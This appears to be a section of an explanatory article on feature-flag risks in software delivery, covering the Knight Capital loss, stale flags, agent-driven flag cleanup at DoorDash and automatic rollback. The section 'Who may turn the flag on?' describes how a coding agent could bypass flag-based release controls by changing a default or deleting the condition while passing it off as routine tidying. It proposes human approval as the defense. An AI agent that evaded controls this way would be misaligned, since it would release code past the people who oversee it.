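Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million in 2012 after it reused an old flag, according to the SEC's regulatory order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's order router, the program that sent trades to the market, still contained Power Peg, a feature the company had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting the feature. In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and gave it the same flag. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

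On 1 August, customer orders began to arrive with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending trades because it could no longer detect that an order was complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced four million trades.

Knight's attempted rollback made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, but incoming orders still carried the flag, which activated Power Peg in the old code, so those servers began to run it as well. Using a new flag name or deleting the old code years earlier would have prevented this.

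Knight's staged deployment had gone smoothly, as Google's had, because nothing yet triggered the dangerous code. Knight had installed its new code over several days, but the flagged orders didn't start until 1 August. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts.

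An old flag can also cause trouble through its default, the value the program uses when it can't reach the flag service. Chandratre and Datar (2026) warn in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that the default in the code may differ from the setting in production. Suppose the date fix has been on for every customer for a year, but its default is still "off". If the flag service fails, the program goes back to the old date format on every British invoice, using code that hasn't run for a year.

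### Ten flags, 1,024 combinations

Each flag doubles the number of possible versions of the program, so ten flags allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) reports 155 active flags in Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, and 403 in GitLab. The number of combinations for GitLab has 122 digits, so no team could test them all.

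Most combinations don't matter, because most flags have nothing to do with each other. A team can test every pair among ten flags in all four settings (both on, both off, and each on alone) with six well-chosen runs of the test suite, and every pair among 403 flags with twelve. But as with the price cache and the bulk update, a run exposes a fault only if some test uses both features.

Removing old flags also reduces the number of combinations. Hodgson suggests that flags for releasing new code should generally last no more than a week or two, but the median flag that Tërnava studied lasted 185 days in GitLab and 734 in Kubernetes. Kubernetes removes its flags through a staged process, so some of that time is deliberate. In both projects, though, developers added flags faster than they removed them.

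### Who may turn the flag on?

If the agent that wrote and merged the date fix can also turn on its flag, the flag isn't an independent barrier. The agent can release its own code to every customer based on the same tests that justified the merge. Many flag services also let an authorised account change a flag directly, without a pull request, so branch protection and required checks don't apply.

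The company could let the agent create flags that are off by default, but have a person or a separate rollout program turn them on. It could also let the agent turn off the flags on its own changes in an emergency, since turning a flag off is usually safer than turning it on. Exceptions include flags that enable a new security check.

An agent that can merge its own code can easily get around these limits. It could change the flag's default from "off" to "on", or remove the condition and keep only the new code. Removing the condition would look like routine tidying, but it would release the date fix to everyone and remove the switch for turning it off. A company that relies on flags therefore has to require a person's approval for pull requests that change a default or delete a flag.

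Agents can also change the wrong flag. Rousseau (2026), in *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*, describes an agent that was helping Rootly, an incident-management software company, move from one flag system to another. The agent confused the two and changed the wrong flag in the wrong system. This broke a feature in Rootly's staging environment for hours, even though the agent's code was correct and its tests had passed.

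### Agents that remove flags

The delivery company DoorDash uses agents to remove old flags. Chandratre and Datar, who work there, report that DoorDash has over 56,000 flags and adds about 2,300 a month. In May 2026, 1,659 were stale, meaning roughly that the code still used them but nobody had changed them for 90 days. Removing one by hand takes an estimated one to two hours.

One agent looks up a flag's live setting and proposes which behaviour to keep. An engineer confirms that choice, and a second agent removes the flag, runs the tests and opens a pull request. Of the 50 most recent removals, engineers accepted 31 without changes and 14 after minor revisions. The other five needed substantial work because the agent had missed part of a long chain of code. The average removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79, so clearing all 1,659 flags would cost about $8,000 in model charges, plus the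 engineers' time.

Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs from the 50 changes, though by the rule of three the true bug rate could be as high as 6%. The result also depends on an engineer confirming each flag's value, because the agent updates the tests to match whichever behaviour it keeps.

### Automatic rollback

Feature-flag vendors now offer to withdraw faulty agent-written changes automatically. LaunchDarkly's *Ship AI-built code with AgentControl or CodeControl* recommends putting every AI-generated change that touches production behind a flag. The team chooses measures and thresholds, and LaunchDarkly's system acts when a measure crosses its threshold. FeatBit, a competitor, cautions that a flag alone doesn't provide this protection, because the team must also set up and test the automatic response.

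Rousseau argues that companies should put more effort into automatic rollback and less into reviewing code faster, since reviewers often can't tell from the changed lines how the code will behave in production. AI is the main author of over 80% of Rootly's pull requests, and the company is building a system that rolls back a deployment when failures use up too much of a preset allowance, though he "won't claim it works yet". He also cites Intercom, where downtime from breaking changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. Rousseau credits Intercom's production safeguards, while Intercom emphasises its AI review, and the figures don't separate their effects.

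There don't seem to be any published figures on how often automatic rollback catches agents' mistakes or makes matters worse. Like a canary release, automatic rollback would probably miss a wrong due date. A rollback program also needs to check whether the previous version still works with the current database. Without that check, it might respond to the failing requests after the column rename by restoring the old version, which needs the missing column, on every server.
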